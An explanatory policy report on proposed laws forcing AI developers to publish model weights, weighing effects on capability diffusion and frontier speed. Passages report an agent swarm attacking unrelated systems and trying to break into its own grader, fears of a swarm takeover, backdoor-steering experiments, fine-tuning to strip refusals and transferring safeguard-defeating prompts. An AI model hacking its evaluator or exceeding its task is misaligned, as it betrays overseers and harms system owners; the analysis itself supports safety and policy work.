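# Forcing AI Developers to Publish Their Models: Effects on the Spread of Capabilities

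## What a release order would hand over

A release order is a law, court judgment or government order that requires a developer to give its technology to the public or to its rivals. In artificial intelligence, that technology is a model, a computer system that a company trains at great expense and usually keeps on its own machines while customers pay to use it. Some writers want governments to require the release of every model on sale, while others would include only smaller or older ones. Governments and courts have forced companies in other industries, from telephones to chemicals, to share technology, and much of the evidence about what a release order might do comes from those cases.

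A release order could affect both how widely existing capabilities spread and how fast developers build new ones, and it could increase one while reducing the other. Much depends on which parts of a model developers must hand over.

### The parts of a model

The model behind a chatbot consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that does arithmetic with them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines a weight as one of the numbers inside a model that together shape what it produces, as cited in Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything*. In training, a computer feeds the model text or other data, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Open-Weight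 Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), an article from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

Anyone with the weights, the software that runs them and enough computing power can run the model and adapt it. One way to adapt it is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on a small set of new examples so that it handles, say, insurance claims or Swahili better. This costs a tiny fraction of what the original training cost. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, notes that fine-tuning can also remove a model's built-in refusals with minimal cost and effort. Licence terms do little to prevent misuse. The same report cites allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models although Meta's licence forbade it.

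To reproduce the model from scratch, a recipient needs the training code and the training data, which developers who publish weights usually don't release. Someone with only the weights can see that the model writes good legal prose, but not which documents, in which proportions, the model learned from. James Landay, who directs the Stanford institute, calls releasing only the weights "open distribution" and reserves the word "open" for releases that include the code, the tooling and either the data or an account of it that outsiders can audit. In his view, open weights let people run a model, but only the fuller release lets them check it and build the next one.

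Building the next model also takes know-how, the skill and unwritten practice that make a technology work or produce its successor. In AI, this includes knowing which experiments failed, how to rescue a training run that goes wrong after six weeks, and how to judge whether a result on a small model will hold on a large one. Staff carry much of this knowledge in their heads. A court can order a company to hand over a file and check that it did, but it is much less clear how a court would order a company to hand over judgement, or know when it had received all of it.

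*Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) divides an AI system more finely, into eight components: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (the standing instructions that a provider gives a model), operational controls and records, the applications built on top, and the people. Each can be more or less open independently of the rest. The paper criticizes policymakers for mostly looking at weights alone, and cites as examples the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA).

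A release order drafted with the same narrow focus would let recipients run and adapt a model, but would help them much less to reproduce or surpass it. It would probably still help a little. A rival can use published weights as the starting point for further training, or for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities. With the weights on its own machines, the rival can generate as many outputs as it can pay for, and no provider can notice.

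### Hosted access, and what possession adds

Most people who use a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at a given time, have only hosted access. They send requests to the model, which runs on its provider's computers, and don't receive its weights. The provider can monitor use, restrict it, raise the price or cut a customer off. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* treats all of these powers as drawbacks of closed models, though a government worried about misuse might see some of them as advantages.

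On a Friday afternoon in June 2026, the Trump administration directed Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline the same day, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. It objected that the directive did not specify the security concern. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that by 1 July the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and Anthropic had restored access. The government could have the models switched off and on again because Anthropic still controlled the machines they ran on.

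Nobody can recall published weights, and even advocates of publishing them accept this. In July 2026 a group of companies that included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI signed a letter urging Washington to support open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the signatories acknowledged that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. A release order is therefore an unusual regulation, because repealing it would prevent further releases but would not withdraw the models already published.

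Anyone the provider accepts as a customer can already use a model's capabilities through hosted access. A release order would also allow use by people the provider would refuse, use for purposes it forbids, and use that continues after it changes its mind or goes out of business. Some of this would help a cautious hospital, which could test one version of a model and keep it unchanged for years, but some would also help criminals.

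### Complements

To use a technology, a recipient also needs what economists call complements, which for AI include chips, data, staff and money. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) describes weights on their own as "inert" because, without tooling, interfaces and engineers, only a small elite with capital and computing power can use them.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. To run at a useful speed, the model needs its weights in the fast memory of the chips that do the arithmetic. Holding one copy takes fifteen data-centre chips with 192 gigabytes of this memory each, and answering requests takes additional memory. Storing each weight less precisely, in half a byte, reduces this to eight chips. A village school without such hardware could do practically nothing with the free weights.

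A recipient can also rent chips. Once weights are public, any company with servers may offer the model to customers. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes how firms from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI already do this with Chinese models, competing until the price approaches the cost of computing. The village school may therefore still gain by paying less for access. But it would again depend on a hosted service, and although it could choose among hosts, each could still refuse it.

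The independence that comes with running a model oneself goes to those who already own the complementary resources, including universities with large computing clusters, some foreign governments and the biggest technology companies. The advantage to these companies is one reason why Nobel and colleagues warn that giants can use openness to entrench their position. User feedback is a complementary resource that is particularly hard to buy. A provider that serves millions of users learns from their requests and corrections, but *If open source is to win, it must go public* points out that this information is scattered when many separate organisations run an open model. Publishing the weights would not by itself give any recipient the feedback that helps a developer improve the next version.

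### Four demands a government can make

Governments can ask AI developers for quite different things, and newspapers tend to call all of them "openness" or "transparency".

The broadest demand is that the developer post the weights, or the weights and more, for anyone to download. A narrower demand is a compulsory licence, in which the state permits rivals to use patented or secret technology without the owner's consent. The licence may go to named firms or to any firm that meets certain conditions. The state can attach a fee and security rules, and it knows who the recipients are. Both demands end the developer's exclusive control of the technology and let others use it for their own ends, and only these two are release orders.

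A government can also demand access only for itself. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for federal agencies to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before their public release. In September the Senate negotiators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a stronger measure that would let the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report in Business Standard. Auditors can learn what a model can do without giving competitors the same capability, unless the auditors' copy leaks.

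The fourth demand is for information. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that US senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford proposed the AI Systems Transparency Act on 24 September 2026. The bill would require companies to disclose what data their models collect, what safeguards they have for children and adults, and what they do to prevent misuse or dangerous operation. Companies could comply fully without releasing any model weights. WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency* adds that the bill covers both closed and open-source models, that companies would have to update their disclosures when they release a new model or substantially change an existing one, and that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce it.

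The line between information and technology can blur, however. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would have the same commission set rules for telling the public about training data and algorithms, which is closer to what a competitor would want to know. Disclosing that a model learned from licensed news archives gives away little, but a full recipe, with proportions and settings, would be know-how, and a law that required it would in effect be a release order. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), a chapter of the NTIA's report on open weights, cautions that compelled disclosures could expose proprietary information.

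That chapter compares three options for the US government: restricting open weights, monitoring them, or accepting and promoting them with tools such as subsidies and procurement rules. None of these would compel a developer to publish, and no law in force as of early December 2026 appears to do so either. Özcan and colleagues surveyed the rules of the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom in mid-2025 and describe no such duty. The state AI safety laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed since then concern safety practices, disclosure and outside audits. Manhattan Institute calls American open releases voluntary and one-off, and proposes making them regular by offering laboratories protection from antitrust law while they cooperate on security, if they commit to publishing capable models on a schedule. Laboratories could decline the offer, so it would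 not be an order. The survey could have missed a clause in some national statute, but the industry would be unlikely to overlook a duty to publish frontier weights.

If anything, Congress has been moving away from forced release. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists bills including the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of advanced systems to maintain the ability to suspend them or shut them down. It is difficult to see how a developer could do this for a model that other people are running on their own computers. If Congress wanted both a kill switch and a release order, it would have to exempt published models from the kill switch requirement or exempt the most dangerous models from the release order.

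### Two dimensions of diffusion

Capability diffusion is the spread of the ability to do something with AI to more people, firms and states. Its breadth is the number of actors who can do a given thing today. The speed of the frontier is how soon anyone can do something new.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) draws a similar distinction between two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more actors can afford a model of a given quality, and the performance effect is that each actor gets a better model for the same money. In the paper's illustration, a large investor reaches some capability first, and by the time a middling investor reaches it, the large investor has a more capable model. A release order would resemble the access effect without the performance effect. It would give the middling investor today's capability immediately,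 but it would not directly make anyone's next training run cheaper. It would affect the frontier by changing how much developers expect to earn and what outsiders can try.

The usual worry about release orders is that they delay new models by reducing what developers can earn from them. Suppose, with invented figures, that one developer has the best model, and that twenty other firms own enough chips to run it but could not have trained it. The developer plans a successor that will cost $2 billion and take twelve months, and expects to earn $3 billion from it. A law then requires the developer to publish the weights of every model it sells. The twenty firms start selling the same model, prices fall towards the cost of computing, and the developer expects its successor to earn only $1.5 billion, less than it would cost to build. The developer waits until chips and methods are cheaper, and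 the successor arrives after eighteen months instead of twelve.

| | Firms able to run today's best model themselves | Months until a better one exists |
|---|---|---|
| No order | 1 | 12 |
| Release order | 21 | 18 |

The order has widened access to models and slowed progress at the frontier. Economists would say it reduced appropriability, the share of an invention's return that its maker can keep.

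The table would change under other assumptions. If one of the twenty firms found an improvement that the developer had missed, the better model might exist after nine months. The order would then have sped up progress at the frontier through follow-on innovation, meaning new inventions that build on an existing one. The first column would hardly change if the twenty firms had no chips, or if they already had a substitute, another model that does the job about as well.

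A larger number in the first column doesn't mean that every user is better off at every date. In month fifteen, for example, the order lets a hospital choose among twenty-one sellers of the older model, but without the order the hospital would be renting the newer model at the price set by its only seller.

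## A law requiring every AI model on sale to be published

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies and governments to slow the development of more capable models. The same day Jake Gold, who builds AI infrastructure in the San Francisco Bay Area, asked Amodei in *An open letter to Dario* (2026) to support a law requiring every company that offers a model to the public to publish its weights on the day it does so. Both men want to slow frontier development, Amodei through inspectors and agreed limits, and Gold through a publication requirement that would badly hurt the leading companies.

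### Amodei's essay and Gold's answer

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for alarm. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because AI systems had become good at helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the one that was grading them. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet.

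The essay proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said his company would do the same. The programmer Simon Willison notes that 1,324 employees of frontier companies had already signed a letter in July asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development.

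Washington was less receptive to a slowdown. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, reports that President Trump rejected one on the grounds that whoever wins AI wins. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote in a post reprinted by Townhall (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. He suspected a bid for regulatory capture, in which an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage.

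Gold thinks Amodei is sincere but still expects regulatory capture. Only the frontier companies understand the technology well enough to write detailed rules about evaluators, computing thresholds or coordination, so they would help to write them. Each incident would then lead to another rule, nobody would remove the old ones, and the companies with the most lawyers would cope best. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) had already listed regulatory capture among the dangers of a market with few sellers.

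Gold's own proposed law can be stated in one sentence, and he argues that companies could not game or dodge it. Anthropic would have to publish Fable on the day of its release, and OpenAI would have to publish its flagship, Astra. Models that a company kept for research or internal use would stay private, although governments could get access to them.

Amodei has not taken up the idea. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation in November, and publishing weights is not among them. The five are risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

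### From publication to a slower frontier

Gold says that the law would slow development but does not explain how. The most plausible reconstruction of the argument is that publication would let competing hosts push a model's price down towards the cost of computing, as they already do with Chinese models. The developer would then recover less of what it spent on training. Investors who foresaw this would put less money into the next training run, so the next model would come later or be less capable.

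Price competition hurts AI developers more than it would hurt, say, bakers, because a price close to the cost of serving a request covers almost none of the cost of training. Vipra and Korinek describe the cost of training as fixed and very high, and the cost of serving each additional request as very low. Amodei described the benefit to users in a July statement for Anthropic, calling harmless open-weight models a public good because they cost users nothing beyond the computing power to run them.

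A post on the forum LessWrong, *how do open ai models affect incentive to race*, puts the argument into a formula. Let f(x) be the daily value to a customer of a model that cost x to train. If the best open model cost x and a company has a closed model that cost y, customers will pay at most the difference in value for the closed one. With n customers over m days, the company's revenue is

nm(f(y) − f(x)).

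The post leaves out the cost of serving customers, so this is revenue above running costs. Better open models reduce this revenue. Under Gold's law, the best open model would be the company's own, so f(x) would equal f(y) and the revenue would be zero however good the model was.

Gold's law would also reduce the incentive to upgrade more than ordinary competition from open models does. In the post's model, a company whose model is already better than any open one gains nm(f(z) − f(y)) by upgrading from a model that cost y to one that cost z. The quality of the open model cancels out, so the company has as much reason to upgrade as it would without open competitors, unless it expects open models to overtake its current one. Gold's law would remove that gain by requiring the company to publish the upgrade too.

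A worked example with invented figures shows how much depends on time. A model costs $5 billion to train and sells for twelve months. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives hundreds of millions of dollars as the cost of developing a leading model, but the proportions matter here more than the size.) While the developer is the only seller, it earns a margin of $0.8 billion a month. After publication it earns $0.1 billion a month. If it has the model to itself for e months, its profit in billions of dollars is

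0.8e + 0.1(12 − e) − 5 = 0.7e − 3.8.

| Months as the only seller | Total margin ($ billion) | Profit after training cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (same-day release) | 1.2 | −3.8 |
| 3 | 3.3 | −1.7 |
| 5.4 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 12 (no order) | 9.6 | 4.6 |

The developer loses $3.8 billion if it publishes the model the day it goes on sale, and it needs about 5.4 months of exclusivity to break even. Gold's law allows no delay, but one that allowed six months would let this developer recover its costs.

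The developer could still make money on a model that cost less than $1.2 billion if it earned the same margin, though its margin would probably be slightly lower. Progress at the frontier would therefore continue, but more slowly.

The baseline of twelve months of exclusivity may also be too long. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the closed frontier about six months ahead of the best open model. If an equally good open model cut the developer's margin after six months, the developer would make only $0.4 billion in profit without the law. The law would then reduce profit by $4.2 billion instead of $8.4 billion, but the investment would barely be worth making even without the law.

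Developers' behaviour suggests that publication costs them money. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports the observation that companies became secretive at about the time their models became economically useful, when secrecy let them keep more of the value. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used data from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, to estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs to owners. Owners who publish must therefore be counting on longer-term returns. A law that applied to everyone would probably reduce some of those returns, since no company could win users by being more open than its rivals.

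### How developers could keep earning

The argument that lower prices would slow the frontier assumes that companies make their money by selling access to their best models. A company could instead keep its best model internal, use it to write software or design drugs, and sell the finished work. In the invented example, a developer that earned $0.3 billion a month this way would do better than by publishing the model, and at about $0.42 billion a month it would recover the whole training cost. The law would then reduce access to AI, because customers who now rent the model would have neither hosted access nor the weights.

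Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said of Amodei's plan that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, Outlook India reported. Gold's law would give them a strong reason to do so, because every model they sold would go straight to their competitors.

This matters even more because recursive self-improvement happens inside the companies. A developer could use its most capable model to build its successor, sell an older model to cover some of its costs, and still comply fully with the law. Gold's exemption therefore covers the models whose progress most alarmed Amodei.

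Congress could close the gap by including any product that depends on a model, but it would then have to decide how much a bank's fraud detection or a film studio's special effects depend on one. Even the short version needs definitions. Gold does not say whether a contract with a single large customer counts as an offer to the public, or who would check that the published weights are the ones the company runs. Settling these questions would take technical experts, many of whom work for the frontier companies, so the risk of capture would return. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) analyses how developers choose how open to make their models in response to openness rules, and covers partly open models that fall short of the legal threshold.

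Other developers could publish their models and still make money. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), points out that copying takes time, which gives an inventor a short effective monopoly even without legal protection. An inventor may also own an asset that the invention makes more valuable. A mining company that finds a way to reach difficult ore profits from its own deposits even if every other mine copies the method. In AI, that asset is often computing power. The Chinese company Alibaba publishes its Qwen models and charges customers for running them on its cloud service. A chipmaker could pay for training and give the model away because everyone who hosts it needs chips.

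With same-day release, the developer in the invented example needs to keep a margin of about $0.42 billion a month after publication to break even. A company that owns its data centres is more likely to manage this than one that rents them. The law might therefore move frontier training from specialist laboratories to cloud companies and chipmakers, even though the proposal is aimed at entrenched power.

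Governments can replace lost revenue too. The Manhattan Institute attributes China's strength in open-weight models partly to state subsidies, and *If open source is to win, it must go public* doubts that the largest open models can last without public institutions behind them. Governments also have strategic reasons to spend. One commenter on the LessWrong post imagines a government that considers itself too far behind to compete, then decides to spend far more on AI after a published model brings its researchers close to the state of the art. Another commenter observes that founders tend to be unusually confident of success, so poor profit prospects may take a long time to reduce training.

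### Followers and foreign developers

Publication also spares other developers from rediscovering what the leader has already found. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this as a benefit of open weights, because actors with less money can replicate, study and build on existing systems. After Meta released its LLaMA model, language-model researchers contributed significantly more on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025). *Position* (2025), which proposes compulsory release of small versions of frontier models, lists faster AI progress as a benefit, the opposite of what Gold expects.

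More activity among followers does not by itself advance the frontier, because a laboratory that catches up six months sooner has only matched what another has already done. But it can then spend its money on going further, and ten laboratories at the frontier have more chances of a breakthrough than two.

Bostrom considered a general rule that pushes developers towards openness and concluded that its effect on the speed of AI development is ambiguous. Such a rule discourages research by reducing monopoly profits, but it also lets researchers in different organisations share information and avoid duplicating work. Bostrom had in mind openness about code, algorithms and ideas, whereas Gold's law covers only weights and would leave training methods and failed experiments private. Gold's law would therefore take away much of the developer's revenue while providing only part of the information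 that might make up for it, which gives some support to Gold's prediction.

Foreign developers complicate the prediction. An American law could reach companies that sell in the United States, but a Chinese laboratory could download Fable's weights on release day, train the model further and sell the result at home without publishing anything. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as approaching the American frontier at a fraction of the cost. If American companies invested less and Chinese ones did not, the law could change who leads without slowing progress at the frontier much. This effect would be separate from what the weights would do for attackers and defenders.

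China could remove this difficulty by adopting the same law. Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join any global agreement on pacing, and Alberto quotes the state-run *Global Times*, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American hegemony. Beijing might object less to a plan that gave it American weights for free, but that would not oblige Chinese companies to publish their own.

### What economic models of openness find

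Economists and computer scientists have built several formal models of openness, which reach different conclusions mainly because they include different factors. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models when a laboratory in a research race would publish voluntarily. Publishing advances the laboratory by a fixed amount, because it attracts outside contributions and improves the laboratory's reputation, which helps it recruit. It also advances each rival by a fixed amount, because rivals can build on the published work. The winner takes all, so each laboratory cares about its position relative to its best competitor. It publishes if its own gain exceeds the amount by which publication advances that competitor.

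Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a leader has made 10 units of progress and a follower 7. Each gains 1 unit by publishing its own work. The follower would also gain 2 units from the leader's published work, while the leader would gain only 0.3 from the follower's. Publishing narrows the gap by 0.7 units for the follower, so it publishes. The leader refuses because publishing would narrow the gap by another unit. The leader ends at 10.3 and the follower at 8. If a law forces the leader to publish too, they end at 11.3 and 10.

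The order moves the frontier forward only because the model contains no prices, revenue or investment, so the laboratories make the same progress on their own whatever they expect to earn. Mladenovic and colleagues leave compulsory disclosure to future work, but their finding that laggards have the most reason to publish without a law is more useful for assessing Gold's proposal. *Open Sourcing GPTs* similarly finds that a large lead in quality over open rivals deters a company from publishing. A release order would therefore mostly change the behaviour of the leaders, whose investment matters most for the frontier.

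Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, do include prices. In their two-period model, a developer sells access to a business that adapts the model into a product, such as a coding assistant. A competing developer arrives in the second period. Openness makes the first developer's model cheaper to adapt, but it also makes the competitor's model cheaper to adapt later. Meanwhile the business gains experience that is useful only with the model it already has. It stays with the first developer if

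kQ ≥ η,

where Q is the amount of adaptation it did in the first period, k is the strength of the learning from that experience, and η is the first developer's openness.

When learning is weak, the developer does best by opening its model fully, charging a high fee and letting the customer leave, a strategy Xu and colleagues call Harvest. When learning is stronger, it switches to Defend, keeping the high fee but restricting openness so that the customer stays. When learning is stronger still, the developer chooses Dominate, with a low fee and somewhat more openness, because heavy early use ties the customer to its model.

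A law requiring full openness changes nothing if the developer would have chosen Harvest anyway, and it raises total welfare if the developer would have chosen Defend. If the developer would have chosen Dominate, the law stops it from holding on to the customer, so it no longer has a reason to keep the early fee low and charges the high one. Total welfare then falls if the resulting first-period loss exceeds the second-period gain from easier adaptation. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

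With the paper's illustrative values and k at 0.26, the formulas imply that the law raises the fee from 0.5 to 2.5 and reduces first-period adaptation from about 5.4 units to 3.1, while second-period adaptation rises only from about 13.6 to 14.1. With the other values unchanged, the trap appears only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the upper limit of the range that the paper analyses. The trap can also disappear if the customer's experience is useful with other models.

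The trap would be a poor guide to Gold's law because it depends on the developer controlling the price of access to its model, and under Gold's law other hosts could undercut the high fee. The warning applies better to a law that requires documentation and tools but leaves the developer as the only seller. Xu and colleagues also hold the underlying model's capability fixed and leave out research spending, so their results concern the use of existing models, not how fast the frontier advances.

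*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how fast three laboratories race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. Finishing early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but faster research leaves less time to learn about safety, and a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three have at stake. In the main scenario, whose figures are illustrative rather than forecasts, racing laboratories devote half their computing power to this research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they devote 0.06%, take 69 months and face a 6% chance of catastrophe.

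The difference comes from each laboratory's reasons to hurry. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe. A racing laboratory accepts another month's delay only if it reduces cumulative hazard by about 0.083. Of this, 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize, 0.005 from each laboratory bearing only a third of the danger it adds, and 0.0025 from ordinary impatience. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead and the contest would disappear. Each laboratory's research would also speed up all the others, so each would bear the full danger it added. Only impatience would remain, and the laboratories would slow to the pace of the common rule.

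Gan reaches Gold's conclusion for a different reason. Gan's model leaves customer payments out of the laboratories' payoffs, so the slowdown comes from losing the lead rather than revenue. Gan's analysis also supports Gold's doubts about inspectors. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much as before from going faster.

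But Gan's result requires laboratories to publish all their findings immediately. A laboratory that delays publication or keeps some research private regains a reason to hurry. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals who read what the others publish. Gold's law would fall well short of full and immediate publication, because weights reveal only part of what a laboratory has learned and internal models would stay secret. To remove the contest as Gan describes, a law would have to make laboratories publish their research as they did it, including research on models they never intended to sell.

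## Smaller copies and later dates

Gold's law would give everyone the whole model on the day it goes on sale. Developers would lose less if they had to publish only a small copy, or if they could wait until the model had earned back its cost. *Position*, an October 2025 paper by Shriyash Upadhyay and three colleagues at the company Martian, proposes the small copy. In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute, a think tank in New York, published its plan for releasing models on a schedule, which could allow for the delay.

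### The analog model

Upadhyay and colleagues would require any laboratory that releases a frontier model to also publish an "analog" of it, with a similar design and between 0.5% and 5% as many weights. The developer would train the analog on the same data and then distil the original into it. One to three months after the original goes into use, the developer would have to publish the analog's weights under a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. It would also have to publish the scripts, or equivalent documentation, that others need to reproduce the work, and a general description of the training data.

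The developer would first have to check that the copy does not help people extract the original's capabilities or defeat its safeguards. Regulators could fine a developer that refused to comply, suspend its future releases or publicise its refusal. The scheme would be voluntary for a year and compulsory after that.

The paper estimates that a copy with 8 billion weights would cost $92,759: $70,053 for training from scratch, $12,290 for distillation, $8,603 for safety training, and $1,813 for three years of hosting. The total is about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model, or 0.2% if staff costs add the same amount again.

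The estimate is probably too low for the copy the proposal describes. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of data. A copy with 0.5% of the weights, trained on all of the data, therefore needs about 0.5% of the original's computation, and a copy with 5% needs about 5%. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge this but answer that the copy can share infrastructure and data preparation with the original. That would save staff time but very little chip time. Eight billion weights would also be too few for a copy of Kimi K3, which would need at least 14 billion.

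Even so, the cost is a weak objection. For the hypothetical $5 billion model, 0.5% to 5% is $25 million to $250 million, compared with a profit of $4.6 billion.

### Whether safety findings carry over

The analog is meant to let outsiders look for faults, and for fixes that the developer would then apply to the original. The evidence that this works comes mainly from experiments with steering vectors. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A steering vector is a fixed list that researchers add to those numbers to push the model towards some behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests.

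*Position* describes an experiment in which Oozeer and colleagues worked with models that contained a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. They found a steering vector that suppressed the backdoor in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights, then used a small neural network to translate the vector for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights and a Llama model with 3 billion. The trigger had worked almost every time in the larger models, but with the translated vectors it worked less than 5% of the time. Vectors made directly for the larger models did at most two percentage points better. Lee and colleagues used a simpler translation to carry seven steering directions from Llama models with 1 or 3 billion weights to one with 8 billion, where they worked as well as that model's own directions.

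These results are encouraging, but the gaps in size were much smaller than the ones the mandate would create. In every steering experiment in the paper, the small model had at least an eighth as many weights as the large one. The mandate would allow analogs with between a two-hundredth and a twentieth as many. Lee and colleagues found that models with 1 billion and 70 billion weights, a gap within that range, represent words in similar ways, but this doesn't show that a fix made for one works in the other.

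In the backdoor experiment, the researchers also knew from the start that both models had the fault. A small copy may not have the faults that matter most. The swarm of agents that alarmed Amodei broke into other computers, and researchers working with a model too weak to do that would have little chance to study why a stronger one does. Upadhyay and colleagues concede that some behaviours may emerge only at frontier scale and that research on transfer is at an early stage.

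Outsiders could not finish the work by themselves either, because translating a steering vector requires the internal numbers of both models, and only the developer has those of the original. The release requirements do not require the developer to test what outsiders find, so the mandate's intended safety benefit would depend on the developer's cooperation.

The successful transfer from Qwen to Llama raises another difficulty, because different companies developed those models. If fixes carry over between unrelated models, researchers can already work on any open model and have less need for an official copy. The best argument for the analog is that it might reproduce quirks that come from one developer's data and methods. Testing that would require a frontier laboratory to make an analog and compare it with the original model, and the laboratory could do this without a law.

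### What a small copy would give away

Upadhyay and colleagues argue that the analog would be a faithful stand-in for the original, citing compression methods that shrink very large models with a loss of capability below 2%. They also argue that it would not take customers from the original because it would be too limited to compete, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim.

Recent small models suggest that the loss in capability varies a lot. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 scored 146.1 with 397 billion weights and 144.9 with 35 billion, a difference well within the margin of error. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 156.1, but GPT-5.4 nano, a small version of undisclosed size, scored 146.2, about the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out nine months earlier.

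A copy as capable as GPT-5.4 nano would have added little to what people could already download in March 2026. About six weeks earlier, Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2. But more people could run the copy. At one byte per weight, its 8 billion weights would fit in 8 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have, so the village school that could do nothing with Kimi K3's weights could use this model.

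An overall score can hide dangerous skill in one subject, however. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI's tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025. On questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in dangerous biology, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model. Models from DeepSeek and Moonshot that were already open did about as well, so this release probably added little danger. But a copy 5% the size of a model as large as Kimi K3 would have 140 billion weights, more than gpt-oss-120b, and in some future subject there may be no open model that does as well.

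Attackers could also use the copy to search for prompts that defeat its safeguards, then try those prompts on the original. If fixes carry over from the copy to the original, some attacks probably do too. An outsider couldn't add a steering vector to the original, though, because it runs on someone else's computers.

Rivals would probably learn more from the documents than from the weights. Upadhyay and colleagues say that developers could keep their training infrastructure and the details of their data private. But they also want the release to be reproducible, and scripts good enough for that would contain some of the developer's know-how. Rivals would learn less from the size of the copy, since a copy with 8 billion weights could come from an original with anywhere from 160 billion to 1.6 trillion.

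The mandate would therefore do little to slow frontier AI development. In the invented example, the developer would still cover its costs unless the copy took almost half of its margin. The proposal might lead to some additional safety research, but it would bring little of the slowdown that Gold wants.

### Antitrust protection in return for weights

Frontier laboratories have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would protect certain kinds of cooperation from liability. They want to work together against security threats, including Chinese companies that steal their models or distil them through fraudulent accounts. In the Manhattan Institute's memo, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose granting the request on the condition that laboratories using the safe harbour publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models have passed independent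 risk evaluations.

Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo*, the newsletter that announced the plan, places the obligation only on laboratories "claiming the safe harbor", which makes it a condition of receiving a benefit. A developer that refused to publish an analog would face fines and might have to stop releasing models, while one that declined the safe harbour would keep its weights and customers and remain subject to ordinary antitrust law.

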